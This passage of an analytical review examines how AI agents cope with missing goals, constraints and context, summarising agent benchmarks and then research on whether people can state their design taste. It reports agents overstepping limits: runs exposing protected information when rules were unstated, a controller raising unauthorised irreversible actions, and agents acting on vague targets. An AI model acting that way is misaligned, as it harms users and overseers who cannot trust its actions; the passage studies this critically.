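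A rule may also be more accurate when the estimates are poor. The agent has to estimate the probabilities and values itself. In REVOIR, a language model scores how well each intention fits the conversation and how good each possible response would be, and errors in either score could reverse a close decision.

### Where the advice would still differ

The two approaches would differ when a mistake is easy to fix. If the readings of a request imply different next actions, PROUR asks a clarifying question, even when the user could correct a wrong draft in a few seconds. REVOIR would often produce the draft instead.

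They also differ when somebody has written the goal down. PROUR sends disagreement about the goal to the user, although a ticket headed "Stop the bot accounts" might settle it. Suppose checking the company's tracker reduces the benefit by 0.1, a question still reduces it by 1, and the tracker contains the answer half the time. On the scale of the earlier example, checking first and asking only if necessary is worth 10 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking straight away, so an assistant that included this option in its calculation would check first.

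The difference matters most for unlikely but serious mistakes. Suppose a payment request has a 3% chance of meaning a different account. If each of PROUR's five readings has a 3% chance of choosing that account, all five will miss it 86% of the time, and the agent will send the money. If the loss from paying the wrong account is 100 and the loss from asking a question is 1, the expected loss from acting is 3, so the agent should ask. REVOIR could still overlook the second account, but it asks its model for intentions that differ from one another, which makes an unusual one more likely to appear on the list.

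The reverse happens with details that don't matter. PROUR may look for evidence to decide between two equally good options, whereas a system that calculates expected benefit would pick either one without searching.

### An experiment that could decide

No published study compares the two approaches under equal conditions. In the PROUR tests, a method called SAGE-Agent, which chooses the question with the highest expected value, solved only 21.1% of the tasks. But SAGE-Agent could only ask the user questions, so the result is little evidence of how well choosing by expected value would work if inspecting were also an option.

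Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, came closer to a fair comparison. They saved an agent's situation at 1,036 points in simulated tasks and, from each point, tried every option open to it:

- asking the user
- searching for information
- making a change it could undo
- making a change it could not undo

The agent then finished the task in its usual way. The researchers scored each attempt on whether it succeeded, and deducted points for the interaction it required and for irreversible actions taken without permission. They trained a controller called SURE-Act to predict these scores and choose the best option.

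SURE-Act, which makes a separate prediction for every decision, scored on average only 0.009 higher than the best fixed option. The difference was not statistically clear once the analysis allowed for similarities between related tasks. Always searching scored within 0.02 of SURE-Act, while always asking scored about 0.17 below it. These results favour simple rules for these tasks, though a test with more gaps in the user's goals might favour a different rule.

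The scores were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the trials, the best option changed at 345 of 725 points over three rounds. One trial of each option is therefore not enough to show which is best, and a controller that learns from single trials will partly learn noise. SURE-Act raised overall scores on complete tasks when it stepped in only occasionally, but unauthorised irreversible actions became more common wherever the researchers reported them.

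A decisive experiment would use the same method of saving and replaying, but vary the kind of gap separately from the stakes, the burden of a question and the ease of undoing a mistake. For example, the sign-up request could lack either its goal or a technical rule, and the agent could work on a test page or the live site. Some missing facts, like the second van's return time, should make no difference to the best result. Each option would need many trials, with real users or simulated ones that correct mistakes as vaguely as people do.

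The researchers could then compare an agent that uses only the kind of gap, one that uses only estimates of costs and benefits, and one that uses both. If kinds matter in themselves, they should still predict the best remedy when the source of the answer, the stakes and the costs are all the same. That seems unlikely, because it is hard to see what else about a gap would make one remedy better than another. But an agent that uses kinds could do better in practice if its rough rules are more reliable than a language model's estimates.

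## Whether different gaps cause different failures

Sorting gaps by kind is useful only if different kinds do different damage or need different remedies. Three experiments from 2026 measured the damage by removing one kind of information at a time from complete tasks. The kinds were goals, constraints, context and, in two of the experiments, inputs such as files, so the results mainly concern missing information about goals and the environment.

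### Critical, divergent and harmless gaps

For *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks for agents. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. After checking that agents could do at least part of each task with the full instructions, they had a language model delete one or two important pieces of information. One task, for example, told the agent to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version names both files and the spreadsheet to create, but doesn't mention the calculation.

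The researchers tested whether a deletion mattered by running agents on the shortened task several times and comparing how the attempts ended. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if every attempt succeeded in the same way. They also had to discard some tasks because the shortened version was still a sensible request. For example, cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users leaves a request for all users, and an agent that answers it has made no mistake.

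Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 had a critical gap, 54 had a divergent one, 15 had a benign one, and 18 had turned into new tasks. These proportions are a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the method is designed to delete important information. The researchers also chose the final 285 tasks to fit a target mix of the three kinds of gap.

Vague wording lowered success more than deletion did. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the information was deleted and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a complete omission is easier to notice.

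### How much success returned when agents could ask

The researchers then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who had the full instructions. They also told the agents that information might be missing and that they should ask for it. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the answers helped than of whether agents notice gaps on their own. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

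On MCP-Atlas, average success was 96% with full instructions, 44% with gaps, and 73% with gaps when agents could ask questions. The corresponding rates were 66%, 30% and 37% on TheAgentCompany, and 91%, 73% and 79% on SWE-Bench Pro. Asking questions recovered over half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany and a third on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison is less exact for the last two because some original tasks produced several shortened ones.

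The recovery was incomplete partly because agents asked about the wrong things. A language-model judge found this fault in 41% of the attempts that included a question, and in 58% of such attempts that failed. In a summary of the work, Pu and colleagues add that missing information can cause further failures once an agent has started.

The next table averages the results across models for each kind of missing information. The first figure in each cell is success without questions and the second is success with them.

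| Missing information | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 43% → 70% | 31% → 39% | 61% → 71% |
| Constraint | 33% → 72% | 43% → 48% | 75% → 77% |
| Input | 40% → 76% | 30% → 31% | 84% → 91% |
| Context | 83% → 87% | – | 81% → 92% |

The most harmful kind of gap differed by benchmark. Missing constraints did the most damage on MCP-Atlas, and missing goals did the most on SWE-Bench Pro. Context gaps were nearly harmless on MCP-Atlas, but only 12 tasks there had one. The rows also overlap, because a task that lacked two kinds of information counts in both.

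A gap's severity was a much better predictor of the benefit of asking than its kind. On MCP-Atlas, when agents could ask questions, success rose from about 10% to just over 60% on tasks with critical gaps and from 65% to 73% on tasks with divergent gaps. It stayed at 94% on tasks with benign gaps. Success on tasks with critical gaps starts low by definition, but the large improvement was not guaranteed, because the answers could have failed to help.

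Agents could also manage with fewer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. The improvement in partial progress fell only from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

### Unfinished work, extra searching and broken rules

*LHAW* mainly measures whether a task succeeds. *AM-Bench*, by Huang and colleagues, also examines how agents fail. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (programs that supply a model with tools and manage what it reads), for 20,160 runs. The researchers scored every run against the complete version for completion (producing the required result through the required steps)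 and compliance (obeying the task's restrictions, even those the agent had never seen).

| Incomplete part | Completion | Compliance | Both | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal | 19.8% | 93.4% | 18.7% | 123,100 |
| Context | 25.7% | 91.8% | 23.6% | 173,500 |
| Constraint | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.8% | 132,000 |

Goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Context gaps added about 66,600 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run, probably because agents had to find and compare possible sources. Constraint gaps left completion almost unchanged but cut compliance by 73.0 points.

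Records from one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, show the behavior behind these figures. When the goal was missing, 72% of runs never took the final action. When the context was ambiguous, 75% used a distracting source, such as archived material. When the constraints were missing, 95% exposed protected information, compared with under 1% of runs with complete instructions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that goal gaps hinder completion, context gaps raise costs and constraint gaps weaken compliance. This understates the effect of context gaps, which cut completion by 51.3 points, nearly as much as goal gaps did, so the extra searching usually failed to find what the agent needed.

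The wording of the tasks probably exaggerates the effect of missing constraints. In one task, an agent has to find meeting times. The full version forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that the material is private and unnecessary. The version without constraints removes the ban and the warnings, and also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice breaks the hidden rule. No run in the missing-constraint condition both finished its task and complied, but this result reflects wording that encouraged violations as well as the absence of the rules. When the constraint was only ambiguous, 46.6% of runs complied.

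Runs could also count as incomplete for reasons other than wrong content. In a task about access logs, one run submitted a report that passed the content checks but counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a required step and opened a preview tool. Some incomplete versions of the requests leave out how to submit the result, and missing procedural instructions like these explain part of the fall in completion. Runs where the agent stopped to ask a question also counted as incomplete because nobody replied, even when stopping was the right choice.

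The drop in success varied widely within each kind. When constraints were ambiguous, success fell by 22 to 72 points for the middle half of tasks, but two tasks had higher success than with complete instructions. *AM-Bench* also found lower success with missing information than with ambiguous information for all three kinds, the reverse of the pattern in *LHAW*. The two sets of tasks make information ambiguous in different ways, so neither result establishes whether missing or ambiguous information is worse in general.

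The constraint results still point to a danger that completion scores would not reveal. Suppose the company with the sign-up page forbids using real customers' addresses in tests, but nobody tells the agent. The agent could copy a thousand of them into its test data and deliver a page that works perfectly, so the user would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### What the estimated gains from asking measure

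Because nobody replied to the agents in *AM-Bench*, the researchers had to estimate how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × observed success + *C* × success with complete instructions

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. Estimated success exceeded observed success by an average of 15.3 points for goal gaps, 8.1 for context gaps and about 3.2 for constraint gaps.

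The small overall gain from asking about missing constraints mostly reflects how seldom agents asked. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the estimated gain in those runs was 64.8 points. Multiplying the two gives the overall gain of 3.2 points. When goals were missing, agents asked over six times as often, in 31.8% of runs, and the gain in those runs was fairly similar, at about 75 points.

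If agents always asked, *C* would equal 1 in every run, and estimated success would be 76.5% whatever kind of context was missing. Missing constraints would then show the largest gain, because observed success in that condition was zero. The estimates are useful for judging how much agents' current questions could achieve, but they can't show which kind of question is most valuable.

For constraints, the estimate for each run in which the agent asks a question may also be too high. It assumes that the user gives a complete answer, but real users may not know the rule. It also assumes that no harm came before the question. If an agent opens a file of passwords and then asks whether it may, the estimate replaces that run with one in which the file probably stayed closed.

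The harness also affected how often models asked questions. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to get models to ask more often by changing the software around them.

### When the answer arrives

An answer may help less after an agent has built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested this with 84 tasks from *LHAW* and four models, one of which attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. The researchers turned off the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the same model typically needed with complete instructions.

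The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing information | Cases | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
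| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early almost restored full success, but learning it 70% of the way through did not help. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants data for a spreadsheet but doesn't name a format. Agents that learned at the start to use CSV produced the right file. Two of the three models that learned this halfway had to discard three to five steps, and by 90% every model had already finished in the wrong format.

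The paper's abstract generalises too far from this result. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it arrived after 90% of the work, although the abstract states that it loses nearly all its value after 10%. The abstract also claims that agents do worse when they receive any kind of information after the midpoint than when they never receive it. The table contradicts this for goals, inputs and constraints on SWE-Bench Pro. For example, success was 0.68 when constraints arrived at 90% and 0.56 when they never arrived. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, perhaps because agents' success rate was only 0.20 even with complete instructions.

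Late answers may do less harm in coding tasks because an agent can go back and edit what it has written, whereas the short tasks in MCP-Atlas often have one correct approach. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks normally took one step, so all five messages arrived right after that step, whether they were scheduled for 10% or 90% of the way through.

The evidence is even weaker for the claim that input information keeps some value until about halfway through a task. When the information was supplied at that point on MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 0.36, compared with 0.33 without it, a difference of about one case in 28. The researchers found statistically clear benefits only for critical goal and constraint gaps, and only up to 30% of the way through. They also report that models agreed on which tasks went well, and conclude that the timing effects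 come from the tasks. But models would also agree if some tasks were harder than others and timing had no effect.

Delay also wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, all the steps before a message at the 10% mark also appeared in runs with complete instructions, but 21.7% of the steps before a message at the 90% mark did not. That figure is an upper limit on the waste, because the agent may have learned something useful from some of those steps.

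In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, models could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Claude still succeeded in more sessions (11%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2), so asking earlier and more often wasn't enough by itself to produce a higher success rate.

### Unclear targets and missing preferences

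An independent experiment supports the idea that some gaps do more harm than others, but its ranking of them is different. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or undoing a software release. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how clearly it identified the target and how far the consequences could spread, while keeping the surroundings and the correct action the same.

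Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a precisely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest reference. Making the intended action unclear lowered the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. How far the consequences could spread made almost no difference. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a uniquely named target helps an agent work out what the user wants done, but a clear action doesn't identify the target. *AM-Bench* found more damage from goal gaps, but its missing-goal versions remove the request, which is a more extreme omission than vague wording.

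As with the "later" flight, an unclear target may need two remedies. The agent can list the old branches itself, but the user may have to pick one.

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing taste by removing the scope, the technical terms or the user's stated preferences from questions to research agents. Without the scope or the terms, the reports met the original need substantially less well. Removing preferences did less damage, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Citations were about equally accurate in every condition, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on a broader question than they intended.

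This is weak evidence that missing information about taste is harmless. Only 150 questions contained preferences to remove, while 477 contained a scope, so a real effect was harder to detect. The preferences also included criteria for a useful answer, not just taste. And a language model graded the reports against fixed criteria, so the scores don't measure whether the person who asked would have enjoyed a different style or layout.

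### What follows for the four kinds

The evidence supports treating missing goals separately from other gaps, at least when a mistake would be hard to undo. Losing the goal did serious damage in both *LHAW* and *AM-Bench*, and on MCP-Atlas an answer about the goal helped far more near the start. An agent should therefore settle the goal before doing work that depends on it. The SWE-Bench Pro results suggest that an agent that realizes late that it is unsure should usually still ask, because the answer may save the work.

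Environment gaps seem to need dividing further. An agent that doesn't know which database to use has to choose one before it can proceed, so it has a reason to look. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to look for it, and may break the rule while finishing the job. Inspecting the environment suits the first case, but in the second, someone has to state the rule in advance or the system has to block the forbidden action.

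User facts may cause either problem. A missing delivery address stops an order, but an agent can plan a dinner without knowing about a guest's allergy. None of the experiments tested user facts separately, so this is extrapolated from the results for inputs and constraints. If this is right, whether a gap stops the work may predict the type of failure better than the kind of context that is missing.

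The amount of damage a gap causes doesn't by itself determine how to fill it. *LHAW* let agents ask, *AM-Bench* estimated the effect of an answer, and the timing study supplied the answer unprompted. None of them compared asking with inferring, inspecting and defaulting for the same gap. The benign gaps in *LHAW* show that agents sometimes don't need to ask, but not which of the other methods they used.

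The gaps were also artificial. People tend to leave out what seems obvious or what they don't realise matters, while these researchers deleted pieces from finished instructions. The categories in *Asking What Matters*, by contrast, came from real bug reports. The simulated user in *LHAW* had the exact missing words, which many real users would not have. *LHAW* and the timing study used GPT-5.2 and other models of its generation. Models have improved since then, and newer ones may fill some of the critical gaps without help.

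A replay experiment like the one outlined for choosing between kind and expected benefit could also settle this question, if it used real requests and gaps that did similar damage when left unfilled. The people who wrote the requests would later supply the full context, answer the agents' questions and judge the results without knowing which remedy had produced them. Their judgments would include taste, which has been missing so far. The researchers would record success, broken rules and how much of the user's time each remedy took.

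Such a study would need many more tasks than the timing study, which had 18 cases, several of which shared a task. It would need about 42 separate tasks in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.78 to 0.50, as on MCP-Atlas, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

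## Whether people can state their taste

Asking the user can supply missing context only if they can put the answer into words, which is most doubtful for questions of taste. A user may know at once whether they edit code, but only be able to say that the new sign-up page should look "clean", which rules out very few pages. The same user might immediately know which of two clean pages they want if they saw both.

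Taylor's library visitors also struggled to say what they wanted, but they could often explain what they wanted it for. Someone who likes one blue more than another may have no purpose to explain. Either the user has a settled taste they can't describe, or they have no preference until they see the options. An assistant should handle these cases differently.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

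The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. His example was that we can pick out a familiar face from a huge crowd but usually can't say how we recognise it. He also described how the police at the time worked around this problem. A witness who couldn't describe a face chose matching noses, mouths and other features from a set of pictures and combined them into a fair likeness.

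If taste is tacit in this sense, the user has a preference before the assistant asks about it. The user's choices should then reflect it consistently, and the assistant only needs a better way to find it than asking the user to describe it.

### Preferences that form during a choice

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered a more radical explanation, that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review, opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences often work the way the last umpire describes.

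Much of the evidence comes from gambling. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets gain 9 chips on average. People first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those people then put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and prices implied opposite preferences. Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to amounts of money, so people setting a price start from the most they could win and don't adjust enough for the poor odds.

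Economists repeatedly tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions, but mostly failed. The reversals disappeared only in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent, and people choosing a page layout don't get that kind of training.

Gambles are very different from page layouts, though. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money, and they may be rarer still when nobody has to name a price. But the general finding isn't limited to prices. Simon and colleagues (2008) concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision in front of them and aren't bound by those preferences in later decisions.

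If the user's taste is constructed in this way, past choices predict the next one less well. How the assistant asks also affects the answer. A user might give one layout a higher score out of ten but pick the other when asked to choose between them, and neither answer would be the user's "real" preference.

### How much designers agree

An assistant doesn't need to ask about taste that nearly everyone shares, because a default will do. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured how much professional designers agree about app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of each of 100 screens, making 600 pairs. Twenty designers, each with at least a year's professional experience, judged every pair and had to pick a winner.

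Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Since they would agree on about half the pairs by guessing, Peng and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here alpha is 1 − (0.376 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.25. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

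Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of legal terms. A sign-up page is a form, so a conventional layout is a fairly safe default, although people might disagree more about the login screen. These differences are rough, because the 100 screens covered 20 types, with only about five of each.

Low agreement doesn't prove that designers have different tastes. Suppose all 20 had the same taste, but each picked the wrong screen a quarter of the time through haste or indifference. Two designers would both be right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so they would agree on only about 62% of pairs. Showing each designer some pairs twice would have helped separate taste from noise. Peng and colleagues didn't do this, though they did notice designers changing their minds while deciding.

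*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked more specific questions. Two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos, social media posts and other graphics from four image models on nine criteria, with 80 design briefs for each. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Adding 1 to tau and dividing by 2 gives the chance that two people prefer the same item. The table shows this chance for some of the criteria and for three older datasets that the researchers used for comparison.

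| What people compared | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|
| AI images in a photographic style | 65% |
| Designs, on whether the text follows the brief | 61% |
| Films | 61% |
| Designs, on whether the layout follows the brief | 59% |
| Designs, overall | 58% |
| Types of sushi | 57% |
| Designs, on choice and spacing of type | 56% |
| Designs, on colour harmony | 55% |

Designers agreed with each other on graphics about as much as ordinary people do on films or sushi. They agreed most on whether the text was right, which is about whether the design does its job. Their agreement on colour harmony, which is much closer to pure taste, was only slightly above chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers agree more where the profession has clearer rules.

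Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers belonged to camps with incompatible tastes. If they did, majority votes should sometimes go in circles, with most designers preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce such a circle for 21% of briefs, and the designers produced one for 6% to 15%. The researchers conclude that the designers had a weak shared taste plus noise, rather than separate camps.

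That conclusion is too strong. If three designers in a group of five like spare pages and two like busy ones, the three win every vote. Their consistent order becomes the majority's and no circles appear, so the test can miss this simplest kind of division. Zhu and colleagues also did not have designers repeat their judgements, so their "noise" may include a good deal of stable personal taste.

### Shared and private taste

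Psychologists have separated taste from noise by having people rate the same things twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and then rate them all again a week later. If everyone gives a picture high marks, the taste for it is shared. If one person likes it much more than others do, and still does a week later, that is private taste. Differences that don't survive the week count as error. The researchers calculated

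private share = person-by-picture variation ÷ (person-by-picture variation + picture variation)

where picture variation is how much the pictures' average ratings differ, and person-by-picture variation is how far individuals depart from those averages in a repeatable way. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the private share was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. A second version of the measure, which also counts some people's generally higher ratings as taste, gave 0.79 and 0.44. Leder and colleagues summarise the results as about 75% and 40%.

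*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern across more kinds of image. People agreed much more about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives the agreement as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These percentages seem to come from correlations between people's ratings, so they aren't comparable with the designers' 62.4%. Individuals were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement on art.

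Edward Vessel suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) that judgements of faces and landscapes are more likely to affect everyday decisions, which leads people to value similar features. A web page is man-made, like a building, so this work would predict a lot of private taste in web pages. But people who want to finish a form quickly have reason to like the same things in it, which may be why forms stood out in *DesignPref*.

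The repeated ratings are also evidence against the idea that people make up their taste each time they are asked. Leder's participants had lasting likes and dislikes about paintings they had probably never seen before the study. However, they answered the same question on the same scale both times. Slovic's reversals appear when the question changes, so a preference can be repeatable and still depend on how someone asks about it.

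People with consistent taste may still be unable to describe it. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024), people rated the beauty of images and then estimated the average and spread of their own ratings for sets of four. Their estimates of the average were fairly accurate, but their estimates of the spread were almost unrelated to the actual spread. People were also poor at judging the spread of plain numbers, so they may have struggled more with statistics than with self-knowledge.

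Even where taste is shared, a default works only if the model can predict what people like. Zhu and colleagues tested how well nine existing models could predict which of two designs most designers preferred. None scored above 55%, where random guessing would score 50%. A small model trained on the designers' own judgements reached 61%. The nine didn't include the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

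### Showing instead of asking

An assistant can learn about a user's taste without a description, because the user can react to specific designs instead, as with the drafts discussed earlier. The assistant can show the user two sign-up pages and ask which is better, or ask for pages the user already likes. It can build several variants and let the user keep one. It can also watch what the user corrects, since someone who changes a grey button to green has in effect compared the two colours.

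Variants are safer than comparisons or examples if people form their preferences on the spot, because the user chooses among versions of the page they need. Comparisons and examples are more useful if taste is stable, because the assistant can also use them for the next page.

Peng and colleagues tested how far comparisons can go. They started with UIClip, a model that gives a screenshot a score for design quality, and trained a separate copy on 360 of each designer's choices. Training adjusts the scores to reduce

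loss = max(0, *m* − (score of the chosen screen − score of the rejected screen))

The loss is zero once the chosen screen leads by at least the margin *m*, which is larger when the designer called the screen "much better" rather than "better". The researchers then checked how often each model predicted the same designer's choices on 120 new pairs.

| Model | Choices it learned from | Correct predictions |
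|---|---|---|
| UIClip, one designer | 360 | 60.16% |
| UIClip, one designer, ignoring strength of preference | 360 | 57.24% |
| UIClip, all designers pooled | 7,200 | 57.45% |
| UIClip, a sample of the pool | 360 | 56.73% |
| GPT-5 with eight of the designer's own choices | 8 per prediction | 58.89% |
| GPT-5 with eight averaged choices from all designers | 8 per prediction | 57.62% |
| GPT-5 with no examples | 0 | 57.70% |

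The model trained on one designer's data beat the model trained on 20 times as much data from everyone. This is some evidence that the designers' disagreement wasn't all noise, since a designer's random slips would not help predict their later choices.

However, the gain of 2.7 percentage points is small, about three more correct predictions per designer out of 120. The personal model beat the pooled one only when designers also said how strongly they preferred a screen. GPT-5 did as well as the pooled model without being given any of the designers' choices, so most of what the pooled model learned from those choices was probably already available as a default.

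The designers took about 90 minutes to judge all 600 pairs. Few people would do that for a sign-up page, though a company might for a whole product. Providing eight examples takes far less effort, but it improved GPT-5's predictions by only 1.2 points. More recent models may learn more from that few.

### Marks on an unfinished page

An assistant can also build the choices into the page. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) first asked ten people what they would change in interfaces that Claude had generated. The participants suggested 332 changes but said they often wouldn't have asked for them, partly because a polished page looked finished. One participant said the page would have felt open to change if it had used plain boxes instead of shadows and rounded corners.

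The researchers then built Ditto, which generates working interfaces and marks the uncertain parts. It might start with a rough sketch, tint an assumed value, leave a slot empty, or offer a calendar as an alternative to a list. The user can respond to a mark, ignore it, or type an ordinary request.

In the first study, 12 people each used Ditto for a learning task, a writing task and a planning task. They responded to 139 of the 330 marks. Participants said where 169 of their preferences had come from: 63% had emerged when they saw the mark, and the rest were already on their minds. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the page as it was if they hadn't seen the alternatives.

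This fits both Slovic's account and Polanyi's, because someone who recognises a taste they have always had and someone who forms one on the spot could both say that it emerged on seeing the mark. Checking whether people repeated their choices would help distinguish the two accounts, and mostly they didn't repeat them. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next. But the pages were so different that the whole study contained only six pairs of comparable choices, too few to show that taste was unstable.

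In 79% of the choices people made through the marks, they took an alternative that Ditto had offered. The options came from a model, so its defaults still limited the result.

Participants seemed more consistent in how they liked the system to ask. How welcome they found the marks in the first two sessions predicted how welcome they found them in the third (a correlation of 0.69). Kim and colleagues report that differences between people explained 43% of the variation in this measure and differences between tasks only 4%. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 12 people, three tasks and 36 sessions, an analysis of random numbers would on average attribute about 31% of the variation to people and about 6% to tasks.

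In the second study, three of the participants used Ditto for their own projects over three or four days. From the fourth session, the system adapted its marks to a profile of how each person liked to be asked. All three broadly recognised themselves in their profiles, and they preferred adjusting a few sliders, such as one for how noticeable the marks were, to choosing individual kinds of mark. Each person's own history was barely better than everyone's combined history for predicting which marks they would respond to. For two of them, it was better than the combined history for predicting how they would feel about the marks.

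Neither study compared Ditto with a system that has no marks, or measured whether people ended up with better pages. Participants welcomed marks they ignored almost exactly as much as marks they used, so counting clicks would not show which marks they welcomed.

### How far words can go

People can say more about their taste than these difficulties suggest, at least after they have seen some options. Thirteen of the designers in *DesignPref* revisited 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly and wrote a reason for each of their choices. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the reasons and found four recurring disagreements. Some designers wanted a few options on a calm page, while others wanted more information in one view. Some thought light, neutral colours looked trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about large decorative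 pictures, and about whether the screen should have one dominant main button or show more of the features.

An assistant could turn these into four short questions, and most users could answer at least one. "Should the page show everything at once, or as little as possible?" is much easier to answer than "What look do you like?" Kim's participants also got better at stating their preferences with practice. By their second or third session, seven of the twelve could give specific rules for how they wanted Ditto to ask, such as using question cards on text-heavy pages because small marks would get lost.

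The written reasons are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the designers wrote them after choosing, with their earlier choices in front of them. People can give a sensible reason that had little to do with their choice. Designers are also trained to talk about design, while a marketing manager may not be. Even the designers' words can be ambiguous. They often called the screen they preferred "modern" or "professional", but an assistant told to make a page professional would still have to guess whether the person wants it light or dark.

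In company work, the agent can look up some of the company's taste in a style guide or the existing pages. A style guide works best for choices it can specify exactly or illustrate. If it says something like "friendly but not childish", the agent still has to guess what that means, as it would if the user had said it. The guide's choices may also differ from what the person making the request likes, though the company's taste usually matters more for its own site.

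### Comparing descriptions with choices

Researchers could test how well people can put their taste into words by comparing written descriptions with pairwise choices that take the same amount of effort. *Deconstructing Taste* (2026) collected both from the same people, who chose which of two car wheels better fitted a word such as "rugged" and then listed the visual features they had based their choice on. But the study examined what style words mean to people, and someone can tell which wheel looks more rugged without wanting it on their car.

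The *DesignPref* data would make a first attempt easy. Researchers could test how well a model predicts a designer's remaining choices from the written reasons, from the other choices alone, or from both. The comparison would have to account for time, because each designer took about three hours to write 106 reasons and could have judged about 1,200 pairs in that time at the speed of the original study.

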